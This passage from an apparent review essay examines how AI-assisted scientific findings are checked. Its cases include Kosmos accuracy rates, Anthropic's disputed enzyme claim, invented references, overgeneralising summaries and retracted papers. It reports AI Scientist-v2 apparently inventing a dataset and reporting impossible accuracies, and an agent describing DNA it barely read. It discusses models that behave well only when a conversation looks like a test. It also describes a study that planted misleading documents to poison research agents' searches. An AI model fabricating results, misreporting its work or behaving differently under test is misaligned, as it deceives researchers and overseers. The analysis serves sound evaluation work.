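Robin's prediction passed a laboratory test it could have failed, and most research agents have no such result. Ding and colleagues therefore count Robin among the physically validated systems, whose claims have stronger support than those of agents that only run software. But the experiment supports only the narrow claim that ripasudil makes these cells engulf more under these conditions. For the drug to help patients, poor clearance of debris must also contribute substantially to the disease, the drug must reach the right cells at a safe dose, and any benefit must last for years in an ageing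 eye. The cell experiment did not address these requirements, which need studies in animals and patients. Many drugs that look promising in cells fail in those studies.

### Kosmos, checked statement by statement

FutureHouse's later system, Kosmos, spends up to 12 hours alternating between reading papers and analysing a dataset, then writes a report. Its developers had scientists assess 102 separate statements, because a single verdict on a whole report would hide a lot of variation. Mitchener and colleagues (2025) give the results in *Kosmos*.

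| Kind of statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claim about the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines results | 57.9% |
| All | 79.4% |

Interpretations were the weakest category, but they matter most for discovery because a new idea about how something works is nearly always an interpretation. They are also the hardest to check. A reader can rerun an analysis or open a cited paper, but has to know the field to judge whether the two together support a conclusion. Judging from the percentages, only 19 of the 102 statements were interpretations, so the true share of accurate interpretations could be anywhere from about a third to 80%.

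The chance of error also grows with each step in an argument. If a conclusion needs three correct data analyses and one correct interpretation, and errors are independent, all four will be right only about 36% of the time. Errors in the same report probably cluster, which would make that figure too low, but a reader who saw only the overall accuracy of 79.4% would still be far too confident in the conclusion.

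### Anthropic's enzyme claim

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the discovery of a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 agents had spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that the agents found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and picked 20 for a closer look. An agent noticed a row of short repeated DNA sequences and a gene for an unknown protein next to one of the 20. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the system ART.

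Anyone can easily check that the repeats exist, because one virus genome that contains them has been public since 2021. NDTV's *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* reports that Anthropic acknowledges earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself. Anthropic claims as new only the recognition of the repeats and the partner gene.

The system's function is still unknown. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports laboratory tests by Anthropic's scientists, who found small RNAs in the bacterium *E. coli* and in data from a 2022 experiment. Anthropic said its first experiments suggested the system might be programmable, like CRISPR. But in the preprint, which outside reviewers have not yet assessed, the team acknowledges that it did not show that the enzyme is active or what the system does for the virus.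 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless wrote that the company suspected a new gene-editing mechanism, and shares in gene-editing companies fell. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results very interesting but preliminary, and said they did not demonstrate gene editing.

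The preprint also reports a test of the search itself. Anthropic repeated it ten times with the same system and instructions, and none of the runs found the repeats, according to Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026). This does not count against the finding, since the repeats are in the genome whether or not another search finds them. With no successes in ten tries, the chance that a run finds the repeats could still be as high as about 26%, but even at that rate, a run that finds nothing is poor evidence that there is nothing to find.

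A second experiment suggests one reason for the misses. Anthropic asked seven of its models to describe the system from the same DNA. When the DNA was in the prompt, the four most capable models spotted the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. When they had to open files with analysis tools, one model's rate fell to 32%, and in 39% of those attempts it never read a stretch long enough to contain two repeats. An agent can report on a sequence it has barely looked at, and a reviewer could detect this only from the log of the run.

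### Prior work that no search could find

Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he had found the same system in 2022. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that his group had identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year earlier, using the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic says its agents found for themselves. Mestre also disputes the interpretation, saying in elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas* that the enzymes belong to a known type called retrons and don't resemble CRISPR at all.

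Mestre's group had not published any of this, even as a preprint, so Anthropic's statement that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system could be true even if Mestre found it first. Outsiders cannot confirm how closely the two findings match until the Copenhagen group releases its work, with some evidence of when it was done.

The dispute about how Claude found the system is harder to settle. Mestre had used Claude extensively and given it drafts of his dissertation and material about these enzymes, but he says he cannot show that Anthropic used his work. He thinks it more likely that people with prior knowledge guided the search more than the company's account suggests. Anthropic says that Claude was not trained on users' conversations and that its biology team has no access to them. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that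 four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Their expertise could have helped a lot through choices about the database and the instructions, but it doesn't show that they steered the agents towards this result.

Outsiders could better judge how much direction the agents received if they had the prompts, the complete logs and a description of how the data were prepared. To rule out an influence from training, they would also need access to the training data, which only Anthropic can give. The amount of direction and any influence from training affect how much credit Claude deserves and what a laboratory with less expertise could expect from the same agents, but not whether the repeats are real.

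### Testing a method on data it has not seen

In machine learning, the finding is often a method, such as a way of training a model to behave better. Researchers usually validate a method by testing it on held-out examples, which they set aside until development is finished.

Suppose a model gives deceptive answers to 30% of questions, and an agent tries 200 training methods that have no effect. The agent scores each method on a separate random set of 500 questions. Chance alone moves such scores by about two percentage points, so the best of the 200 will show a rate of around 24%. On 500 fresh questions, that method's rate will probably return to about 30%.

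Held-out questions stop being an independent check if the agent sees its score on them and keeps revising, because they then become part of development. The check also depends on the agent having run the test it describes. Undark reports an experiment in which Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues deliberately added noise to the data for a task. Noise limits the achievable score: if someone randomly flips a tenth of the answers in a yes-or-no test, even a perfect method will disagree with about a tenth of them. The AI Scientist-v2, a 2025 system, reported accuracies of 95% and sometimes 100%, which the noise had made impossible. It and another system sometimes seemed to have invented a dataset and reported the results as if they came from the original.

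A more careful use of held-out tests comes from Anthropic's Fellows Program. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had research agents work on ten alignment failures, in which a model behaves against its developers' intentions. Examples are deceiving users, flattering them, and obeying prompts designed to get around its safety training. The agents proposed training methods and data to improve scores on several public benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general ability. The best methods significantly reduced the failures, and the improvement carried over to three further kinds of test.

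| Further test | What success makes less likely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A held-out benchmark | The method only exploits quirks of the benchmarks used in development | Both benchmarks may miss the same behaviour |
| Audits of longer conversations | The improvement is limited to single questions | Behaviour when the model has other tools or recognises a test |
| Models up to 4.7 times larger | The method works only on the original model | Much larger or differently trained models |

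Each of these tests could have exposed a different weakness. Passing all three is therefore good evidence that the methods change measured behaviour beyond the cases used to develop them, and stronger evidence than three more scores on the original benchmarks would be.

The study also compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to devise methods for the same benchmarks. The agents' best methods outperformed the researchers' methods, and starting the agents from the researchers' ideas did not improve their results. But the researchers had to produce one-shot methods, while the agents could search for methods that scored well. The comparison suggests that agents may be the cheaper way to improve a score once someone has defined it. It doesn't show that agents have better research judgement than people who could also test and revise their ideas.

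### When the score is not the goal

The ten failures were well suited to research because public benchmarks already measured them. But developers want a model that does not deceive people in any situation that matters, including those nobody thought to test. A method could teach a model to avoid only the forms of deception found in benchmarks, or to behave well only when a conversation looks like a test. If the held-out benchmark and the audits both miss these problems, all the scores will improve together, and their agreement will look like confirmation that the method works.

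*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this problem could affect automated alignment research more widely. Much of that research consists of fuzzy tasks, for which people have no agreed way to tell a good answer from a bad one. If these tasks are also hard to supervise, agents may make systematic errors that both they and their human supervisors miss, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. This could be worse than finding no solution, because a team with a convincing wrong solution does not know it has failed and may deploy an unsafe model.

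This argument describes what could go wrong but doesn't measure how often it does. It doesn't contradict the results on the ten failures, because those results come from problems with usable scores and the argument is about problems without them. The agents found their methods by improving scores, so their success is weak evidence of how they would do on problems that lack usable ones. Researchers could test the connection on a problem whose answer they know by giving the agents only an imperfect measure of that answer and counting how often improving the measure moved the agents away from the answer.

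### From single cases to rates

A single confirmed case can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. Robin's result shows that an agent can propose a drug with the predicted effect on cells, and the A-Lab's shows that software can misidentify compounds in a working laboratory. Developers choose which successes to announce, and critics mostly examine claims that have attracted attention, so the published successes and errors are a poor sample of what agents produce.

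A report is more informative if researchers fix the list of attempts in advance and include the failures. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* comes closer to this standard. Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 chosen targets and succeeded against 14, with the share of designs that worked ranging from 0% to 90% across targets. Two outside laboratories tested the designs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, though Anthropic reported the results itself. Most of the targets were standard, well-studied ones, so Claude's success rate on obscure targets could be much lower. A protein that attaches to its target would also need much more work to become a medicine.

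Even a complete list of tests covers only the candidates that someone chose to test. Suppose 100 of an agent's 1,000 proposed compounds would work, and the laboratory makes the 20 that look most promising. If ten of these work, the hit rate is 50%, five times the rate for the whole set. But this result gives little information about the other 980 compounds, of which 90 would also work. Testing a few of those at random would give a rough idea of how many working compounds were left out. The same problem was much larger in the enzyme search, where the agents picked 20 genes out of more than 200,000. The ten repeat runs suggest that they could easily have missed something just as interesting.

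## Surveys and audits of how findings are checked in practice

Claims as prominent as Anthropic's enzyme system attract critics within days. Most research doesn't get that attention, and the evidence on how carefully people check it comes mainly from surveys and audits. Survey results depend on people's memory and on who chooses to answer. Audits examine papers and code directly, but often with software that makes mistakes.

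### How long scientists spend checking

In November 2026, OpenAI released a report on scientists' use of ChatGPT that included a survey of 251 scientists. According to UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas*, about 45% found ChatGPT less useful because its answers needed checking or correction. Respondents also estimated that ChatGPT let them finish research tasks nearly twice as fast. They were rating a product for the company that sells it, and the report was not peer reviewed. The survey also probably missed scientists who had given up on ChatGPT because its answers took too long to check.

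*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) has the same gap. It draws on a 2025 survey of scientists who write programs. The survey collected 527 accounts of AI use and asked how each person had decided that the output was acceptable, but people who had abandoned the tools answered different questions. The survey did ask for one specific, recent example, which makes people less likely to describe how they think they should check instead of how they did.

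Estimates of time saved may partly reflect how people feel about AI. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a survey of 63 people about a system that helps with literature reviews. About a third said they highly trusted its summaries without further human checking. People with more trust also expected to save more time (a correlation of 0.30), although none had completed a full review with the system.

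Observing people at work avoids some of these problems. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites a study in which 21 programmers reviewed their coding sessions and labelled what they had been doing. They had spent 22.4% of the time thinking about and verifying suggestions from Copilot, a coding assistant. The share of time spent on checking could be very different when an agent produces a whole analysis.

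Time spent checking is also a poor measure of how well people check. In another study cited there, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in an image, then saw an AI estimate. They gave more weight to inaccurate AI estimates that agreed with their own initial mistakes.

### Why skipped checks look like saved time

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "time saved". On the stopwatch view, it is whatever a clock records. On the ledger view, it is the difference between doing the whole job with the tool and without it, including any time someone later loses to a mistake. An analyst who skips the checks saves time on the stopwatch view but may save none on the ledger view.

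Lijo uses search theory to work out how much a person should check. In a simple version of the model, p is the chance that an AI's output contains an error, κ is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there, and L is the number of minutes the error will cost if it gets through. The chance that an error survives t minutes of checking is e^(−t/κ), so the expected total cost is:

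t + pL × e^(−t/κ)

This is lowest when t = κ ln(pL/κ). The chance that an output still contains an error after checking is then κ/L, which does not depend on p. The best checking time is therefore shorter for a better model, but the same share of checked outputs will still contain an error, until the model is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile.

For example, if κ is 20 minutes, L is ten hours and p is 30%, the best checking time is 44 minutes, and an error gets through 3.3% of the time. If p is 10%, the best time falls to 22 minutes, and an error still gets through 3.3% of the time. Someone who believes p is 10% when it is really 30% saves 22 minutes of checking but lets an error through 10% of the time. The extra errors lose her 40 minutes on average, so she is 18 minutes worse off overall. Lijo gives the general loss as κ(m − 1 − ln m), where m is the factor by which someone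 over-trusts the AI.

In the model, the person who checks also bears the losses from missed errors, but in research much of the loss falls on readers. If the analyst in the example bore only a tenth of the loss, she would do best not to check at all.

### What authors said about an AI checker

Google offered authors an AI tool that checks papers for errors before submission. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, describe trials at ICML 2026, the machine learning conference, and STOC 2026, a conference on the theory of computing. The tool divides a paper into themes and gives the harder parts more computing time. Agents then examine each part with access to the whole paper, and another agent merges their reports. The trials used a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a 2025 model.

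Of the 733 ICML authors who answered a survey, 35.4% said the tool had found significant errors in their theoretical results that took more than an hour to fix, and 31% said they had run new experiments because of its review. Among 124 STOC authors, a smaller share, 11.6%, reported significant errors, perhaps because papers at a theory conference contain more careful proofs.

These percentages may not apply to everyone who used the tool. It reviewed more than 4,700 submissions, so if each respondent answered for a different paper, the survey covered fewer than one in five. Authors whom the tool had helped also had more reason to answer. At the extreme, if it found no significant errors for anyone who didn't respond, it would have found them in about 6% of all submissions.

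The authors also judged for themselves what counted as an error. They had reason to check carefully, since they would have to fix any errors. Only 64.8% at ICML and 55.8% at STOC found the feedback mostly or entirely factual, and some complained that the tool had called correct arguments wrong. The published results don't show how much time authors lost to these false alarms.

Jayaram and colleagues also tested the tool on 26 mathematics and computer science papers with errors that had led to corrections or retractions. Using the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, the tool found 26 of the 29 errors, while a single request to the same model found 16. This is better evidence than the survey that the tool can find real errors, but the test did not count false alarms either.

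### What research systems release

Outsiders can often check an agent's findings only if its developers release enough material. Ding and colleagues audited how often developers do so. They searched for papers on research agents from 2023 to June 2026, found 125 after removing duplicates, and kept 35 that met their definition. They coded 26 of these in full, including 24 runnable systems. Five of the 24 came from fields such as chemistry and materials science, and the team had added a few by hand for comparison.

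| Disclosure | Systems, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| At least one point where a person steps in | 21 (88%) |
| Code | 20 (83%) |
| Prompts | 17 (71%) |
| How the developers selected results | 16 (67%) |
| Random seeds or execution traces | 9 (38%) |
| Any method of checking novelty | 9 (38%) |

One person coded the systems from the full papers and, where available, the source code. A second person coded ten of the systems without seeing the first person's answers. They agreed on 90% of the answers about released materials, but only 60% of those about novelty checks and selection, and 50% of those about how autonomous a system was. Agreement of 60% is poor, because two people who each picked 38% of the systems at random as having a novelty check would agree on about 53% of them.

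The second coder had read only the abstracts, which seldom mention such details, so the disagreements do not show that the first coder was wrong, but the exercise did not confirm the first coder's reading either. The figure for seeds and traces is therefore more reliable than the one for novelty. Both figures come from a small sample. Even if the 24 systems had been chosen at random, nine out of 24 would be compatible with a true share between about 21% and 57%.

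Disclosure also differs from validation. Ding and colleagues didn't test whether the released code runs. They found nine systems that use their results to choose the next step, but only one, CAMEO, bases that choice on an outside check rather than the system's own score. CAMEO is a 2020 materials system that predates language-model agents and uses physical measurements to choose its next experiment. It had the strongest check in the audit, but the coding lists no released materials for it, so a ranking by openness alone would have put it near the bottom.

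### Reviews that a model wrote

At ICLR 2026, about 21% of 76,139 peer reviews were entirely AI-generated, according to an analysis by Pangram Labs, which makes software to detect such text. K-Dense's *Reproduction, Not Generation, Is AI's Killer App for Science*, a company blog post, reports that more than half of the reviews showed some AI involvement. The post gives no error rate for the detector.

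The detector's errors could make the estimate too high or too low. If the detector caught every machine-written review but also flagged 5% of human ones, the true share would be about 17%. If it flagged only 1% of human reviews but missed a fifth of the machine-written ones, the true share would be about 25%. K-Dense puts the previous year's figure at 16.9%, but the two years can be compared reliably only if the same detector scored both.

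Surveys of reviewers have a different weakness, because people may not admit to breaking a rule. In the ICML 2026 experiment described earlier, 22.5% of reviewers under a ban said they had used a model anyway. This figure is close to Pangram's 21%, but it counts people rather than reviews and includes any use of a model. A detector also can't show whether the reviewer read the paper. A reviewer could study it carefully and have a model write up her notes, or write a careless review by hand.

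Workload gives reviewers a reason to use models. Kim and colleagues report that ICML had 17,886 reviewers for 24,661 submissions and required some authors to review. If each paper received three reviews, each reviewer would have had to write about four on average.

### More papers and invented references

Submissions to ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose from 19,463 in 2022 to 45,354 in 2025, according to Jayaram and colleagues, who acknowledge that they can't definitively attribute the growth to AI. Detected model use is also associated with higher monthly preprint output, by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. This could partly reflect ambitious scientists both writing more papers and adopting models sooner.

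Invented references are a clearer sign of unchecked AI output, because anyone can look up whether a cited work exists. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the three preprint archives and PubMed Central, a collection of journal articles. They searched two large databases for each title, used a language model to clean up the unmatched entries and remove non-academic sources, and then searched Google Scholar for the rest. Because some real works still had no match, they took the unmatched share from before language models became common as a baseline and counted only the rise above it as invented references.

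By August 2025 the rise in unmatched references had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. If the trend continued for the rest of the year, these sources would have gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The method can't identify which unmatched references are invented, and it would also count real references that became harder to match after 2022 for other reasons. It misses invented references that combine a real title with the wrong authors.

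*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found a reference in computing education research that had a real title and venue, but every author listed was wrong. The study checked 464 suspicious references by hand and confirmed that 30 were invented. The check was conservative, so the true number may be higher, but counting every suspicious reference as invented would have given a total about 15 times as large.

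Counting methods make a large difference in biomedicine too. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet*, which found a fabricated reference in one of every 458 papers in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the share of papers with at least one invented reference rose by at least two percentage points, or one paper in 50, in every source they studied. Topaz and colleagues checked references that had a standard identifier, which many invented ones probably lack, so their count may be too low. But both studies found a steep rise, as did *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026), which found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference.

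Existing checks miss most invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those in arXiv submissions get past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. They also traced bioRxiv preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. A reviewer could have caught these with a simple search, so journals probably miss many faults that take more work to find.

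### Counting errors in published papers

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used GPT-5 to check 2,500 randomly chosen papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations. A second instance of the model removed false alarms. The sample included 100 papers from each year of NeurIPS between 2021 and 2025. The average number of mistakes found in a NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Most were minor, but 30.8% of the NeurIPS papers had at least one that might affect how readers understood or used the results.

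To test the checker, the researchers themselves reviewed 316 of the mistakes it had flagged and confirmed 263 (83.2%). All 316 came from papers where the checker had flagged something potentially serious. The researchers also planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. The raw counts therefore include some false alarms and miss many real mistakes.

False alarms alone are unlikely to explain the increase. If 83.2% of the flagged mistakes in the 2021 papers were real, those papers averaged about 3.2 real mistakes each. The 2025 average would be no higher only if at most 54% of the flagged mistakes in those papers were real. Length might be a better explanation, because NeurIPS began requiring authors to include appendices in the main file in 2024 and 2025, but the counts also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages. GPT-5 may still be better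 at finding mistakes in recent papers than in older ones, and the researchers did not measure its accuracy separately for each year.

### Does more AI use mean more false findings?

No study here measured both AI use and the truth of the main findings in the same papers, so these figures cannot show how the two are related. Zhao and colleagues come closest. They found more invented references in arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and in individual papers with more such signs. But whether a paper's references are real does not determine whether its findings are correct. Bianchi and colleagues counted errors in papers but did not measure AI use. At ICLR, their counts rose from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025, a period that began years before ChatGPT.

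Differences between researchers who use AI and those who don't could also explain part of any link between AI use and mistakes. Researchers whose papers contained invented references had published much less before 2023 than comparable researchers, and their output then grew faster. Inexperienced or hurried researchers might make more mistakes whether or not they use AI.

Higher output could strain peer review even if AI had no effect on the error rate. If 10% of papers contain a false finding and the number of papers rises from 1,000 to 1,500, referees face 150 such papers instead of 100. Unless the number of referees grows too, each paper will get less attention.

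Researchers could measure the link between AI use and the reliability of findings by drawing random papers from the same field and year and asking experts to check them without knowing which authors had used AI. To find out whether AI caused any difference, they would need to give randomly chosen research groups access to a model, wait for the groups to finish their papers, and then have the results checked.

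## How search, summaries and recommendations affect what is checked and believed

People often come across scientific findings through a search engine, a list of popular papers or a language model's summary. These systems influence which findings people notice and therefore check, and they can state a finding more strongly than its authors did. They also carry accepted claims into later research and into the data that developers use to train new models.

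### How a claim can grow without new evidence

Search, summaries and recommendations can form a loop. In this invented example, a journal publishes a careful version of the lamp paper, in which 100 seedlings of one tomato variety grown under the lamp were on average 12% taller after four weeks than 100 grown without it.

1. A newsletter mentions the paper in its first week, and many people open it. A search tool that ranks papers by popularity then puts it first. A study from another greenhouse that found no difference is on the third page of results, where few people see it.
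2. A model summarises the paper as "Lamps make tomato plants grow taller", leaving out the variety, the four weeks and the number of plants.
3. Twenty research agents looking for ways to improve greenhouse yields find the summary and repeat it in their reports, citing the original paper.
4. The search tool counts the new citations and ranks the paper even higher.
5. A developer trains a new model on the twenty reports, and the model then repeats the claim from memory, with no source.
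6. Someone discovers that a heater stood next to the lamp, and the journal retracts the paper. The retraction notice appears on the journal's website, but the reports and the model stay as they were.

By the fifth step, anyone looking for confirmation would find twenty reports that agree. All of them depend on one experiment, so they provide no more evidence than the original paper did.

### Which findings get read

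Popularity already affects what researchers see. Lee notes that journal impact factors probably influence which articles Google Scholar treats as relevant.

Readers find fewer errors overall when they concentrate on a few papers. Suppose that 100 papers contain one error each and that every reader has a 1% chance of noticing it. If 50 people read each paper, they will find about 39 of the errors. If ten papers get 410 readers each and the other 90 get ten each, the total is still 5,000 readings, but readers will find only about 18 errors. They will find nearly all the errors in the popular papers but fewer than one in ten of the others. Concentrating on the popular papers could still be a sensible use of readers' time if many more people rely on them.

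Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, tested whether AI agents choose papers that are already popular. He gave 1,000 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025, and asked which they would read in full. The agents chose one after another in ten separate communities of 100. In five communities, each agent could see how many earlier agents had picked each paper.

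Agents who saw these counts chose 14.3 papers on average, compared with 17.3 for agents who didn't. Their communities left about 61 of the 114 papers unchosen, compared with 39 in communities without counts. The favourites were largely the same in both cases, so seeing the counts mostly strengthened preferences that the agents already shared.

A second experiment showed that popularity can also mislead agents. In 20 new communities of ten agents, Chupilkin gave randomly chosen papers a false head start of five selections. Agents then chose these papers 60% of the time, compared with 14% for papers without a head start. Because the head starts were assigned at random, paper quality cannot explain the difference. The agents only made reading lists, and all ran on one model, so other models might respond less strongly. But if a system shows agents what earlier agents chose, a few chance early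 selections could give a paper a lasting advantage.

### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

If AI draws researchers towards the same topics, fewer people will be available to check findings on other topics. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; later accepted by *Nature*) examined 41.3 million natural science papers published between 1980 and 2025, of which a language model identified about 311,000 as using AI methods. The researchers placed every paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar topics lie close together, then compared how much of the space was covered by samples of AI papers and of other papers. AI papers covered 4.63% less. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper.

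The 4.63% is a difference between two groups of papers, and AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so it does not mean that science as a whole narrowed by that much. The cause is also uncertain. AI methods need data, and Hao and colleagues found AI papers clustered where data were plentiful. Most of the papers predate language models. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) also found that AI-based work from 2004 to 2024 concentrated on fewer topics.

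Narrowing could even help validation, because teams that study nearly the same question may in effect replicate one another's work, as Hao and colleagues acknowledge. But this helps only if someone compares the results. If the teams don't cite one another, two contradictory findings could both go unchallenged for years.

Research agents may narrow the range of ideas more directly. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) used five agent systems and five language models to generate 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas. Each run started with five related papers and instructions to produce novel ideas. The ideas were 7.5% less varied than human papers from the same areas, and closer to the starting papers than later human work was. Combining ideas from different models or agent systems did not raise the variety to the human level.

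Four of the five models were small ones that anyone can download. A larger model would not necessarily have produced more varied ideas, since those from GPT-5.4, the fifth, were the least varied. The measure compares texts, so it may partly reflect similar phrasing rather than similar ideas. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that papers in the health and life sciences seemed to become more alike after 2022, but much of the change disappeared once the researchers filtered out 105 stock phrases. In physics and mathematics, the variety of topics hardly changed.

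*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) found that scientists worked across a broader range of fields after language models spread. This is compatible with Hao and colleagues' findings, because every scientist could enter new fields while all of them moved towards the same few. There is fairly good evidence that AI-based papers and agents' ideas cluster, but much weaker evidence that language models have already narrowed science as a whole. None of these studies measured how often anyone checked the findings in neglected areas.

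### How summaries change a claim

Many people read only a summary of a finding. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes that make a claim broader: dropping the quantities to describe a whole category ("lamps make seedlings taller"), changing a result from past to present tense ("were taller" to "are taller"), and turning a result into advice ("growers should use lamps").

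Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one such generalisation. Among ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the same abstracts, 65 contained one, and 80 did when the prompt included an instruction to avoid inaccuracies. Summaries by the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, although the newest at the time, ChatGPT-4.5, generalised less than ChatGPT-4o. Using a setting that made the output less random reduced the odds of a generalisation by 76%.

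Peters and Chin-Yee also compared medical article summaries by GPT-4 models, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries that experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. If 40% of the experts' summaries had one, for example, about 76% of the models' summaries would, which is nearly twice the share, not nearly five times.

A broader statement such as "Lamps make seedlings taller" may still be true, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified the generalisations. They counted the change of tense as a broader claim, though it seems minor. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

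Overgeneralised summaries can also mislead people who check findings. A grower who tests the lamp on another tomato variety and sees no effect has refuted the summary but not the paper, which covered only one variety. Others may then reject a sound result because the summary overstated it.

### Retracted papers that stay in use

A successful check does little good if the people who rely on the finding never hear about it. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three downloadable models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models wrongly answered that the article had not been retracted, and they often gave wrong reasons for their correct answers. They made only 28 false claims of retraction for 34,070 sound articles.

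If such a model says a paper has been retracted, that is therefore worth checking. But its answer that a paper is still valid is very weak evidence, because the models also gave that answer for most retracted papers.

Widely used models have made similar mistakes. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers and did not mention the problem in any report. In another test, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles in their answers.

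Retracted papers also end up in training data. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) estimates that peS2o, a collection of academic papers for training language models, contains 12,229 of the 38,422 retracted papers searched for. A model trained on peS2o won't necessarily repeat the retracted claims, since its training data may also include the retraction notices or better studies.

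People also keep using retracted work. In a random sample from the same study, 53% of retracted papers had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. The median number of these late citations was one, but a single paper received 637 of the 2,210.

Many of these mistakes should be easy to prevent. OpenAlex, a public database of research, correctly marked 392 of 397 retracted papers, so a tool that looked up every source before using it would catch most retractions. This check would not catch errors that journals leave in place. CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* reports that none of the more than 4,000 invented references identified in the *Lancet* study had led to a correction or retraction.

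*Dead Science Walking* proposes a score for how well research agents avoid retracted work. The score is 1 minus the share of supporting citations that point to retracted papers without a warning. A report with 50 supporting citations, two of them to retracted papers without a warning, would score 0.96 even if its main conclusion depended on those two.

### One misleading document

Some false claims come from sources that nobody has retracted. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested how easily such sources mislead agents that search for evidence and write long reports. They invented a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks, had a model write convincing documents supporting it, and added these documents to the material the agents could search. They counted an agent as misled on a task only if its report endorsed the false conclusion.

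The share of reports that reached the false conclusion rose from zero with no misleading documents to 54.7% with one, averaged over two open agent systems that each ran on three models. Adding more misleading documents made little difference, but their appearance and timing mattered.

| What varied | Lowest rate of misled reports | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the documents | Social media post: 37.5% | Scientific paper: 61.0% |
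| Authority of the named institution | Low: 46.2% | High: 61.0% |
| Position in the search results | Last: 64.5% | First: 66.2% |
| When the agent received them | Before the research: 40.5% | Just before the final report: 85.5% |

The agents could have avoided many of these mistakes. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with search tools all classified as misleading, including the three models that the agents used. Those three models therefore rejected the documents when asked to check them, but often accepted them while writing a report. *DRNOISE* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which agents accepted a ready-made answer instead of consulting the records that could confirm or refute it.

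Extra checking helped, but not reliably. With no defence, one of the agent systems was misled in between 60% and 76% of its reports, depending on the model. Instructing it to verify evidence lowered this to between 37% and 57%. Without that instruction, a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim lowered it to between 20% and 58%. Using both defences worked best for two models, but for the third it worked worse than either alone. The second agent searched the same contaminated material, so it could find the misleading documents again and treat them as confirmation.

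Google's Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, was also vulnerable. One document misled 27% of its reports, and three misled 54%. It was much better at ignoring sources with little authority, which misled it only 8% of the time.

These rates do not measure how often agents go wrong in ordinary use, because Zhu and colleagues put the false documents where the agents would find them. Newer models may also be harder to mislead. The effect of format is still worrying for science, because a wrong or retracted paper has the same format as the sources the agents trusted most.

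### An AI audit six days before a vote

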